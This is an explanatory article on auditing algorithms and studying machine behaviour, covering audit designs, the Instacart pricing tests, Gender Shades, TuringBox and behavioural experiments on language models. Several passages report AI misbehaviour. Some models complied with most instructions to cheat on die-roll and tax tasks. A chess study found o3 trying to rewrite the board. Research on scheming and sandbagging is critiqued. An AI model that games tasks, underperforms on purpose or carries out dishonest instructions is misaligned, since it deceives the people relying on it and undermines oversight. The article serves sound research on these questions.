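# Infrastructure for Auditing Algorithms and Studying Machine Behaviour

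## What an algorithm audit is and what it needs

An algorithm audit is a systematic test or inspection of an algorithm to learn how it behaves or whether it meets a stated standard. Academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators and hired firms all audit the systems that rank news feeds, set prices, screen job applicants and answer questions. Most of them work from outside, because companies keep their code secret and each user sees only their own results. Some researchers argue that algorithms deserve a behavioural science of their own, like those that study animals and people.

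A shopper on the American grocery delivery app Instacart sees one price for a box of cereal and cannot tell what the app shows to anyone else, so outsiders have to run tests to compare prices. In September 2025 Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the newsroom More Perfect Union ran five sessions with volunteers, four by video call and one in a conference room. In each session everyone chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in the cart at the same time and took screenshots without buying. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) reports that the app showed 74% of the items at more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Where an item's price varied, the gap between lowest and highest averaged 13%, and whole baskets differed by about 7%.

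The testers could not establish why the prices differed. They compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and past use of the app, and found no difference larger than chance would produce, though with only 193 usable records they could have missed a small effect. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, Instacart attributed the gaps to "limited, short-term and randomized tests" by some of its retail partners. It also told CBS (2025) that retailers had long tested prices in physical stores. Random assignment would produce the pattern the testers saw, in which prices differed with no detectable link to who the shopper was. It would also weaken the report's estimate of a $1,200 yearly swing for a family of four, which holds only if one household consistently gets the most expensive baskets and another the cheapest.

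Fortune (2025) reported on 22 December that Instacart was ending the tests. Instacart said families buying the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. Ten months later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. The orders are part of a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law, as James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Volunteers could prove with screenshots that prices differed, but the reasons are in company records, and demanding those takes legal power.

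### From housing tests to internet platforms

This use of "audit" comes from research on housing, not from accountancy. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Researchers later applied the method to employers. In an in-person audit, trained testers with matching stories apply for the same flat or job and differ, as far as possible, in only one trait. In a correspondence test, the researcher sends written applications instead. For example, two CVs show equal education and experience, but one carries the name Emily and the other Lakisha. A coin toss decides which employer gets which CV. This spreads differences between employers evenly over the two names, so a gap in replies can be attributed to the name. Human testers never match as closely as two CVs, and they may behave differently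 if they expect discrimination.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed extending the method to internet platforms. Their opening case is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, so the airline's staff chose ranking criteria that put its own flights first. The company's president told Congress that the airline had built the system for this advantage. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule requiring that each reservation system's ranking criteria and their weights be given to anyone who asked.

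Reading a disclosed algorithm in this way is called a code audit, the first of the five designs on the list. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much by itself, because programs don't contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and what a program does depends on the data it runs on. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Some of them ended up running it on data to see the results.

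The other four designs work from outputs. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what a platform showed them or collect their searches and results. People's memories are unreliable, and researchers cannot tell what caused a pattern without controlling the inputs. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries. A journalist at The Atlantic used this design to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. Scraping also lacks random assignment. A sock puppet audit allows it because programs pose as users and the researcher decides which trait each simulated user has. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans replace the programs, as the Instacart shoppers did. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising, largely because, as they read US computer crime law in 2014, using programs to impersonate users was probably illegal but hiring people to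 do the same work was not.

Auditors also have a scientific reason to study real people. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) point out that simulated users may be poor copies of real ones, and that without a benchmark against real users nobody can tell whether an effect exists outside the artificial profiles. Real users bring their own browsing histories, but the researcher then loses control over how they differ from one another, a trade-off between realism and control that auditors have faced ever since.

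*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of the field's literature, treats auditing as a diagnostic tool within a wider effort towards algorithmic justice. The term "audit" has since come to cover much more. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorts hundreds of assessment methods by scope, from open-ended exploration to a single metric, and by independence, from internal review to adversarial outside audit. Bogen rightly objects that vague terms let a company complete a checklist and call the result an audit. Anyone who reads that a system "passed an audit" needs to know who tested it, against what standard and with what access.

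### Inputs, outputs and access

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives a common notation for the outside designs. The target system (the algorithm, model or platform under study) is a function A: X → Y, which maps each input in a set X to an output in a set Y. The auditor submits an input x and records the output A(x). On a flight search site, x is two airports and a date, and A(x) is an ordered list of flights. On a personalised platform, x also includes everything else the system uses, such as location and account history, and the auditor seldom knows the full list.

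Some audits check a rule. If the flight site declares that it ranks by cost, then for any two flights in positions i and j, i ≤ j must imply cost(i) ≤ cost(j). A single search that places a more expensive flight above a cheaper one proves a breach. An auditor who finds no breach but has not tried every possible input can only put an upper bound on how often the rule fails. After N random queries without a violation, the failure rate is below about 3/N at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced a violation at least 95% of the time. After 500 clean queries, for example, the rule could still fail on up to about 0.6% of inputs.

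Often the auditor has no rule to check, because the site promises only "relevance". In that case, the auditor collects many rankings, fits a local model that imitates the target system, and studies the imitation to see whether price, duration or airline best explains the order. Researchers did something similar with Uber. They used several smartphones to measure supply, demand, waiting times and surge prices, then fitted three regression models to predict the next surge. An imitation has its own errors, and Le Merrer and colleagues, writing mainly about French law, expect courts to give such evidence less weight than a plain breach of a rule.

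All of this assumes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the system's internals, such as its weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input). People often call the levels in between grey-box access. For example, an auditor might see the probability a model gives to every possible answer instead of only the answer it returns, or learn which features a ranking system uses but not how it weighs them. Company documents, training data and the results of in-house experiments are a separate kind of access. An auditor can have all of these without any access to the model itself, and the FTC asks for this kind of material in its pricing orders. Researchers have started to measure how much each level adds to an audit.

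### A worked comparison

In an invented example of the simplest black-box comparison, an auditor sets up 1,000 simulated users who differ only in stated gender. A coin toss assigns the gender, giving 500 men and 500 women. All of them visit the same pages, and the auditor logs whether a certain job advert appears. It appears for 60% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 10 percentage points.

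A gap can arise by luck, so the auditor computes its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the test were run again and again:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1 points.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 4 to 16 points. Zero lies outside it, so luck is a poor explanation. With only 100 profiles in each group, the same gap would have a standard error of 7 points and an interval from about −4 to 24. That interval includes zero, so the auditor could not rule out luck. The formula also works only if the profiles are independent. If all 1,000 run from one server on one afternoon, the platform may treat them as a batch, and the true uncertainty would then be larger than the calculated one.

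Because a coin toss assigned gender, the auditor can say that stated gender caused the gap for these profiles, but not how. The advertiser may have asked for men, the platform may have predicted that men would click more often, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women and crowded out the job advert. Each of these would produce the same 10-point gap, but a court or regulator might treat them very differently. If the auditor had instead collected records from 500 real men and 500 real women, even the claim that gender caused the gap would be in doubt, since the men might have searched for different jobs beforehand.

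### The parts of an audit infrastructure

Sandvig and colleagues ended by calling for an "algorithm observatory", a permanent body with the money and staff to audit platforms routinely. One-off audits are expensive because each team has to build the same infrastructure again.

An auditor needs a way to reach the target system, whether through user accounts, a browser or an interface for programs. The auditor also needs inputs, and some are much harder to produce than others. Search terms are easy to write, but a test of a hiring tool needs realistic CVs, and using real people's CVs raises questions of consent. The auditor must then immediately log what the system returns because, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) observe in a later overview also called *Auditing Algorithms*, the content is dynamic and short-lived. Weak logging limited the Instacart study, which relied on volunteers' screenshots.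 The researchers could use the records of only 193 of the 437 people who sent in data.

Storing data creates privacy duties. Bodo and colleagues built a browser plug-in, Robin, that routes a volunteer's web traffic through a server where software copies, filters and stores it. They planned to recruit 1,600 members of an established Dutch survey panel. Capturing the data was fairly easy, and most of the effort went into deciding what not to keep. Robin recorded only visits to an approved list of sites, and its filters had to remove passwords, card details, private letters and data on people who had never agreed to take part. It could not record what volunteers did on their phones, which the team considered its most important limitation.

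Computing power matters most when an audit runs thousands of browser sessions or queries a large model many times. Staff have to keep the software working as sites change. Without legal permission, an auditor may be unable to use the other resources, because collecting evidence can itself breach a platform's terms of service, privacy law or computer crime law.

Software exists for some of these jobs, but there is hardly any for others. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a 2024 survey that sorted 435 audit tools by the stage of an audit they serve.

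| Stage of the audit | Tools in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Discovering harms and choosing targets | 43 |
| Setting standards (principles, checklists, documentation) | 194 |
| Controlled access that the system's operator provides | 13 |
| Collecting data from outside (scraping, donation, simulated users) | 43 |
| Analysing performance (accuracy, fairness, explanation) | 126 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
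| Advocacy after an audit | 14 |

Standards and performance analysis account for 320 of the 435 tools, or 74%. An auditor who already had the data and a fairness metric could choose from dozens of packages, but there were few tools for getting the data or making a company act on the result. For-profit companies had built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, so outsiders depended on the goodwill of the firms they wanted to examine. The survey found no tool for cleaning and managing audit data, although making sense of tables and columns took up 90% of one government auditor's work. A journalist described scrapers that "break all the time".

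The counts are two years old, and the change since then is easier to illustrate than to measure. The 2025 abstract still lists harms discovery, communication and advocacy as neglected, and adds that many evaluation tools work in only one language. The survey found little work on tools that affected people help to design, but such work has continued. Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching and teachers worry that generative AI will misrepresent both.

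## The case for studying algorithms as behavioural subjects

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) argued that scientists should study algorithms from outside, by examining how they behave, even when the code is open to them. The article appeared in Nature and had 23 authors, including computer scientists, economists, psychologists, biologists and employees of Facebook, Google and Microsoft. It proposed a field in which scientists would observe machines and experiment on them, much as ethologists do with animals. The field's subjects would range from simple trading rules to driverless cars.

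The argument for studying algorithms as behavioural subjects starts from how widely they were already used. In 2019 algorithms ranked news, scored borrowers, set prices, traded shares, directed police patrols and informed parole decisions. Few people could say how these systems reached their results. A short program can train a model so complex that its makers struggle to explain how it produces an output from an input. Even if a law forced companies to disclose the algorithms they keep secret, this complexity would remain.

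What an algorithm does depends on the people and programs around it, and its effects can grow with scale. A false story may have little effect if it reaches a few readers, but it may matter to a whole society if it spreads through a social network. Nobody could predict from the network's ranking code alone how far the story will spread, because that depends on what users do with it.

Rahwan and colleagues concluded that the field needs randomised experiments, observational studies and population statistics. The engineers who build these systems rarely learn such methods, and they mostly measure whether a system does its intended job, such as labelling photographs accurately. The premises show that reading code is not enough, but they give no reason to ignore code when it is available. Rahwan and colleagues also include a system's internal mechanism among the things to study.

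### One news feed, four questions and three scales

"Machine behaviour" takes its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for founding ethology. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of a behaviour covers the mechanism that produces it, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution.

Suppose a social media feed tends to put angry political posts near the top. The mechanism is whatever triggers this now. Perhaps the system predicts which posts will draw comments, and angry posts draw many. Development is how the feed came to behave this way. Engineers chose comments as the thing to predict, trained the system on records of past users, and let it keep learning from new ones.

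Function concerns why the behaviour persists, and the paper's own example is social media. A site that maximises engagement (clicks, comments, time spent) may increase political polarisation, but a site that does not maximise it may lose out to its rivals or go out of business. The company therefore has a reason to keep the ranking even if nobody there wanted more polarisation. Evolution concerns the behaviour's longer history across companies. Firms copy successful designs, staff carry them from one employer to the next, and programmers reuse old components, so a feed may count clicks today because an early successful feed did. Unlike an animal trait, a new software behaviour can reach millions of copies in one update, and a patent or privacy law can stop it from spreading at all.

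Explanations by mechanism and by function point to different remedies and need different evidence. An engineer can change the mechanism by giving comments less weight, but if the company depends on engagement to survive, the next version may bring the problem back. An outside auditor can investigate mechanism by varying the posts and watching their rank, whereas studying function mostly means studying business incentives. Function is in one respect easier to study in companies than in animals, because managers often write down why they chose a metric, and a regulator can demand the documents.

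Researchers can ask all four questions at three scales. For a single machine, they compare how the feed behaves under different conditions, such as before and after an election, or give identical posts to several platforms' feeds and compare the rankings. For groups of machines, they study how the feed interacts with other programs, such as automated accounts that post whatever ranks well and filters meant to catch them. The paper's examples at this scale include flash crashes, which are sudden market falls that interacting trading programs can cause.

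The largest scale includes people. Users comment on the angry posts the feed shows them, and the system learns from those comments and shows more angry posts. A test with fixed inputs would miss this loop, because the users' reactions are part of the cause. Rahwan and colleagues considered such mixed systems among the most important and the hardest to study. They cited a few laboratory results, including an experiment in which simple bots helped groups of human players coordinate, but saw an urgent need for studies of feedback in natural settings.

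### The AI knowledge gap

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had tried to measure how little attention existing systems receive. Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* that researchers build AI systems faster than anyone studies how those systems behave. They described a behavioural study as having three parts: a system, a systematic set of stimuli and a measure of the response. In one example, the stimuli were photographs of parliamentarians, the systems were commercial face-recognition programs, and the response was the gender each program assigned.

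A search of the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 1987 and 2017 found that the cumulative total of papers classed as building models rose faster than the total classed as studying existing ones. An abstract counted as building a model if it contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce", and as studying existing models if it contained "we study", "we examine", "we compare" or "we analyze" and none of the building words.

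The paper calls this proxy evidence, and it is weak even as a proxy. An abstract that opened with "We examine why existing classifiers fail on dark photographs" and later mentioned a new test set would count as building, because any building word overrides the others. Conversely, an abstract containing "we analyze" could count as a study even if it described a mathematical proof about an algorithm nobody has deployed. Cumulative totals also exaggerate the trend. If a field published ten building papers and two studies every year, the gap between the totals would grow from 40 after five years to 80 after ten, even though priorities hadn't changed. The paper also notes that AI conferences commonly reject papers that offer no specific technical advance, so studies of existing systems tend to appear elsewhere, as the face-recognition study did at a conference on fairness.

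Their explanation for the gap is more convincing than their count. AI researchers earn credit for novel systems, and only 6% of 400 authors at two leading conferences had shared their new algorithm's code, so outsiders often had nothing to test. The proposed remedy was TuringBox, an online marketplace where some people would upload algorithms and others would examine them. Testing has since grown enormously, and *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes an "explosive growth of benchmarks". The harder problem now is knowing what these tests measure.

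### Experiments on language models

Language models made psychology-style experiments easy to run, because a researcher can give a model the same written instructions as a person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on cheating. In the first ones, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, according to the number they reported. When people reported for themselves, about 95% were honest throughout. Others had a simple program report for them. Among those who wrote a rule for each number, about 75% asked for honest reports. The share fell to about 50% among people who chose example data to train the program, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The size of that last drop is uncertain, because only one of the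 dial's seven settings counted as honest and people choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either humans or language models to carry out. Across the die-roll task and a task about declaring taxable income, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. On the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%.

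People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents could overcome this reluctance by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied populations of 24 copies of a language model. They repeatedly paired two copies at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each copy's prompt listed its last five encounters and never mentioned a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

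Some letters won more often than others, even when a single copy with no history showed no preference. In a version with only two letters, the bias appeared by a copy's third encounter. After one history of two mismatches, copies chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that history, copies chose Q only 45% of the time. The researchers also planted copies that always played the losing letter. A large enough minority of these converted the whole population, and the size required depended on which letter they had to displace.

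### One behaviour, two explanations

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the models had formed a convention by themselves. Language models learn from the scientific literature, which includes many papers on games like this one, so they may be repeating what they absorbed. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge. A population could agree on a letter through either spontaneous coordination or recall, so we cannot tell from the agreement alone which occurred. Any science that works from behaviour has this problem, as in the job-advert example, where several causes could explain the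 same gap.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points to results that the two explanations predict differently. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. They recommended sticking with the first letter that produced a match, but if players did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Models repeating a known outcome would also ignore a stubborn minority, yet minorities overturned settled conventions. Some populations of Llama 3.1 dropped an established letter without a minority pushing them to.

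These results show that the models were not reciting a fixed outcome, but they could still have been recalling a rule. A model that had learned from its training data to copy its recent partners could also follow a determined minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may supply such a rule, but their claim is about what happens when many copies of a model apply it to different histories. The collective bias is their best evidence, because it is hard to see how Llama could have learned from any published paper which letter to favour. They concede that recall may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. When they questioned models about this game in early 2024, most gave existing research as the basis for their choices.

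Behavioural experiments can therefore rule out explanations if researchers can find a situation in which the explanations make different predictions. These experiments seldom rule out all but one explanation, and evidence from inside a model can narrow the choice further.

### Apes, dogs and blame

Calling an output "behaviour" makes it tempting to attribute intentions to the system that produced it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They recall that a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which enthusiasts took as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose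 signs included a sixteen-sign "sentence" that repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in studies of AI. GPT-4 is widely said to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. A study of cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as hacks, although Summerfield's team accepted its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In a paper on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the researchers had told or trained the models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

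The authors criticised the methods used in work published by mid-2025, but did not conclude that models cannot scheme. They asked researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, add control conditions, state their theories and use mental vocabulary only where the evidence supports it. They were calling for better behavioural research, which is also how Terrace corrected the ape studies. Rahwan and colleagues had similarly warned in 2019 that machines may show forms of intelligence quite unlike those of people or animals.

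The vocabulary also affects who gets the blame. A company might prefer "the algorithm discriminated" to "we trained it on biased records". Rahwan and colleagues addressed this worry by comparing algorithms to dogs. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible, but studying how dogs behave still helps to predict bites. The comparison understates the makers' responsibility, since a dog's owner did not design the dog or decide what it would want. But behavioural research can also show where responsibility lies. In the die-roll experiments, people asked for more cheating when the interface let them do so without spelling it out, so the choice of interface was partly responsible for the result.

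### Tests written for people

Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and this is where the study of algorithms as behavioural subjects has had the most trouble. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments designed for humans assume a subject with a body, beliefs, desires and a continuous sense of self.

Comparing scores also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both groups. A psychologist can learn something about a person who agrees with "I get nervous easily" because people who agree with it also tend to show other signs of anxiety. If models' answers do not correlate in the same way, a high score means something else or nothing at all. *Position* (2025), which calls for an end to evaluating AI with human tests, treats invariance as necessary for comparing people with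 models.

Checks of individual psychometric tests on language models have given mixed results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models, and a personality test was reliable and valid for eight of 18. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and personality. Models towards one end of this dimension agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while models towards the other end tended to give socially desirable answers. Two models might therefore differ on an empathy scale mainly because one denies having feelings.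 This interpretation is partial, because human ratings of what the items meant explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items tracked the dimension.

The natural reply is to write better questionnaires. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends redesigning the instruments for models before giving up on the traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers were consistent and fell into five stable traits. Contreras then had 151 people and a panel of three language models rate the models' responses to ordinary requests on the same traits.

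The human and machine raters agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The self-descriptions matched the human ratings best on verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. On a trait Contreras named responsiveness, self-descriptions matched the machine raters (0.53) better than the human ones (0.18). A researcher who used only language models as judges might have concluded that these self-descriptions were accurate, though the difference rests on one test that barely reached significance.

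The new items did not close the gap, so human vocabulary cannot be the only problem. The result also favours the original behavioural programme, because samples of models' behaviour gave better evidence than the models' answers about themselves. Li and colleagues reach a similar position by argument. They defend experiments that set a model a task and record its choices, which assume only that the model responds measurably to stimuli, and criticise questionnaires for assuming that it shares a person's mental structure.

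Using models as stand-ins for people in experimental tasks has its own difficulties. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews large replication studies in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in psychology, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Language models often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes showed effects where the original study had found none. These mismatches are a problem for researchers who want to replace human participants, but they are findings for researchers who study the models themselves.

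### Findings that go out of date

A new version of a language model may behave differently from the last, whereas an ethologist can expect next year's gulls to behave much like this year's. Köbis and colleagues tested six warnings against cheating on the die-roll task, using three wordings in two positions. GPT-4 refused most requests to cheat whichever warning it was given, even a mild reminder, but the three newer models still complied with most requests unless the user's message ended with an explicit prohibition.

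Closely related models can differ widely. On the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, the 50 models' scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

The best answer to this objection is that a good test remains useful after its results go out of date. Researchers can cheaply rerun the die-roll task on each new model and use the changes between versions as evidence of how the behaviour develops and evolves. Testing several models at once also helps to separate findings that hold across models from those specific to one. All four models in the letter game formed conventions, but they favoured different letters.

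Repeating a study works only if researchers report exactly which version they tested and how. Iyad Rahwan's web page *Machine Behavior* lists a 2026 reporting checklist for language models in behavioural science. It also lists a 2026 paper on "LLM pollution" of online studies, which occurs when language models answer questions meant for human participants and could distort the human data in these comparisons. Live platforms are harder to study repeatedly than downloadable models because a company can change its feed without notice and outsiders can't rerun last year's version.

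## Controlled tests on hosted systems

An audit is easier to repeat when the target system runs on a shared server or behind a programming interface (API) that lets outside programs send it inputs. Every tester can then send the same inputs to the same system and check other people's results. The tester also controls the conditions, with no real users to complicate the results.

### TuringBox

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab proposed TuringBox in 2018 to close the AI knowledge gap. The marketplace was to be a laboratory of this kind for algorithms in general. *To Understand Digital Advertising, Study Its Algorithms* (Low, 2018) reproduces an article from The Economist on the problem they hoped to solve. Computer scientist Alan Mislove's group often spent months writing code before it could gather any data about a platform, and social scientists who couldn't code could not do such work at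 all. The MIT group named its platform after the boxes in which the psychologist B.F. Skinner studied animals under controlled conditions.

On TuringBox, contributors would upload algorithms and examiners would test them. An examiner would launch a "box", which combined the three parts of a behavioural study: a stimulus, one or more AI systems and a metric for the outputs. A box for face analysis might combine a set of photographs, four commercial classifiers and the error rate for each skin tone. The platform would run the photographs through all four classifiers and return the scores, so the examiner would not need to write code. If the platform had no suitable system, the examiner could post a task asking contributors to supply one.

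Epstein and colleagues listed five requirements for such a platform:

- Customisable metrics: examiners can define their own measures, such as a particular kind of fairness, and apply them to a chosen subset of the inputs.
- Centralised implementation: everyone tests exactly the same implementation, with its settings on record, on any input they like.
- Centralised evaluation: benchmarks from different research communities run in one computing environment.
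- General compatibility: the platform can take new kinds of AI problem as well as existing ones.
- Full scope: the platform covers systems at three levels of access.

At the first level, the code is available and runs on the examiner's machine or the platform's server. At the second, the algorithm stays on its owner's server and examiners query it through an API. At the third, the system has no official interface, so examiners need a custom script to observe it "in the field", as researchers had done to study price discrimination on shopping sites. Contributors could upload scripts for the second and third levels, so examiners could in principle use TuringBox to test a company's product without the company's help. But only the first level gives examiners a copy that the owner cannot change.

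The group compared TuringBox with seven existing platforms and tools on five requirements. None of the seven met the requirement to cover all three levels, and the best of them, Algorithmia, met the other four. TuringBox met all five, but the group was scoring its own plan against working products.

*TuringBox*, by Epstein, Payne and colleagues, describes a demonstration version of the platform. Contributors uploaded a Python or JavaScript file, which the platform tested with a dummy input to check that it ran. Each algorithm then ran in an isolated virtual environment to protect the server from misuse. Visitors could try two audits. One compared how commercial image-recognition services treated people of different body types. The other tested services that rate how positive a text is, by swapping words such as "white" and "black" throughout a large body of text and comparing the ratings.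 The paper gives no results for either audit.

The group relied on reputation instead of payment. Contributors would earn points for their algorithms' accuracy, fairness and other measures of performance, and examiners would earn them for studies that their peers and the contributors rated highly. Academics had a plausible reason to join, since any system they uploaded would automatically be compared with its rivals. Companies had much less reason. Epstein and colleagues hoped companies would want to show that their algorithms were unbiased, but a company that uploads a product cannot choose which tests examiners will run. A bad result could reduce its sales or lead to a lawsuit, and reputation points would be poor compensation. Rewarding good scores would also tend to attract contributors whose algorithms least needed an audit.

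Iyad Rahwan, who led the group, accepted that advertising companies would be reluctant and planned to start with less sensitive systems, such as open-source software for processing language. The group ultimately wanted to test Facebook's news feed and Amazon's product recommendations. Even a willing company could not simply upload these systems, because it could not upload users' reactions with them.

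According to Low, Rahwan planned to finish the software by the summer of 2018, publish the code and hand the platform to a non-profit organisation. The platform seems never to have opened to the public. The questions page on the TuringBox website describes it as "not yet a functional site" and says a full version is coming soon. The MIT Media Lab now lists the project on its *Archived projects* page.

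### Gender Shades and its re-test

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In April and May 2017 they sent photographs of 1,270 members of parliament to commercially available gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two existing test sets consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so a good score on either was little evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore chose parliaments with many women, three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in the Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

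Overall, the classifiers identified gender correctly for 88% to 94% of the faces, but the errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women. IBM's classifier was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women (about 94 of 271) and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men (about 1 of 385).

Most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, whose photographs tended to be sharper, so photo quality could have produced the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Differences between countries' photographs cannot explain this result. Skin colour may still not be the direct cause, since it may correlate with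 face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not disclosed.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, while Microsoft and Face++ each took about six months. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the new versions in August 2018, and through classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested.

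| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

*Error rates in gender classification, from Buolamwini and Gebru and from Raji and Buolamwini.*

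Public naming probably helped, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only weak evidence, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well.

It is also uncertain how much the classifiers improved on other faces. The researchers hadn't given the companies the photographs, but anyone could have used the paper to reassemble them from parliamentary websites and tune a product to them. The error rates also depended on the scoring rule. In its own replication, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, because it counted only the answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident.

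### Face tests since then

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now provides for face analysis software much of what TuringBox was meant to provide for every kind of algorithm. Developers submit their software without giving away its source code or training data. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see, so they cannot tune it to the test. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes these tests as free, open to developers worldwide and protective of their intellectual property. Purchasers and policymakers use the results, so a good score can help sell the product, which is a much stronger incentive than reputation points. By April 2025, 16 developers from ten countries had submitted 22 algorithms that estimate age from a face.

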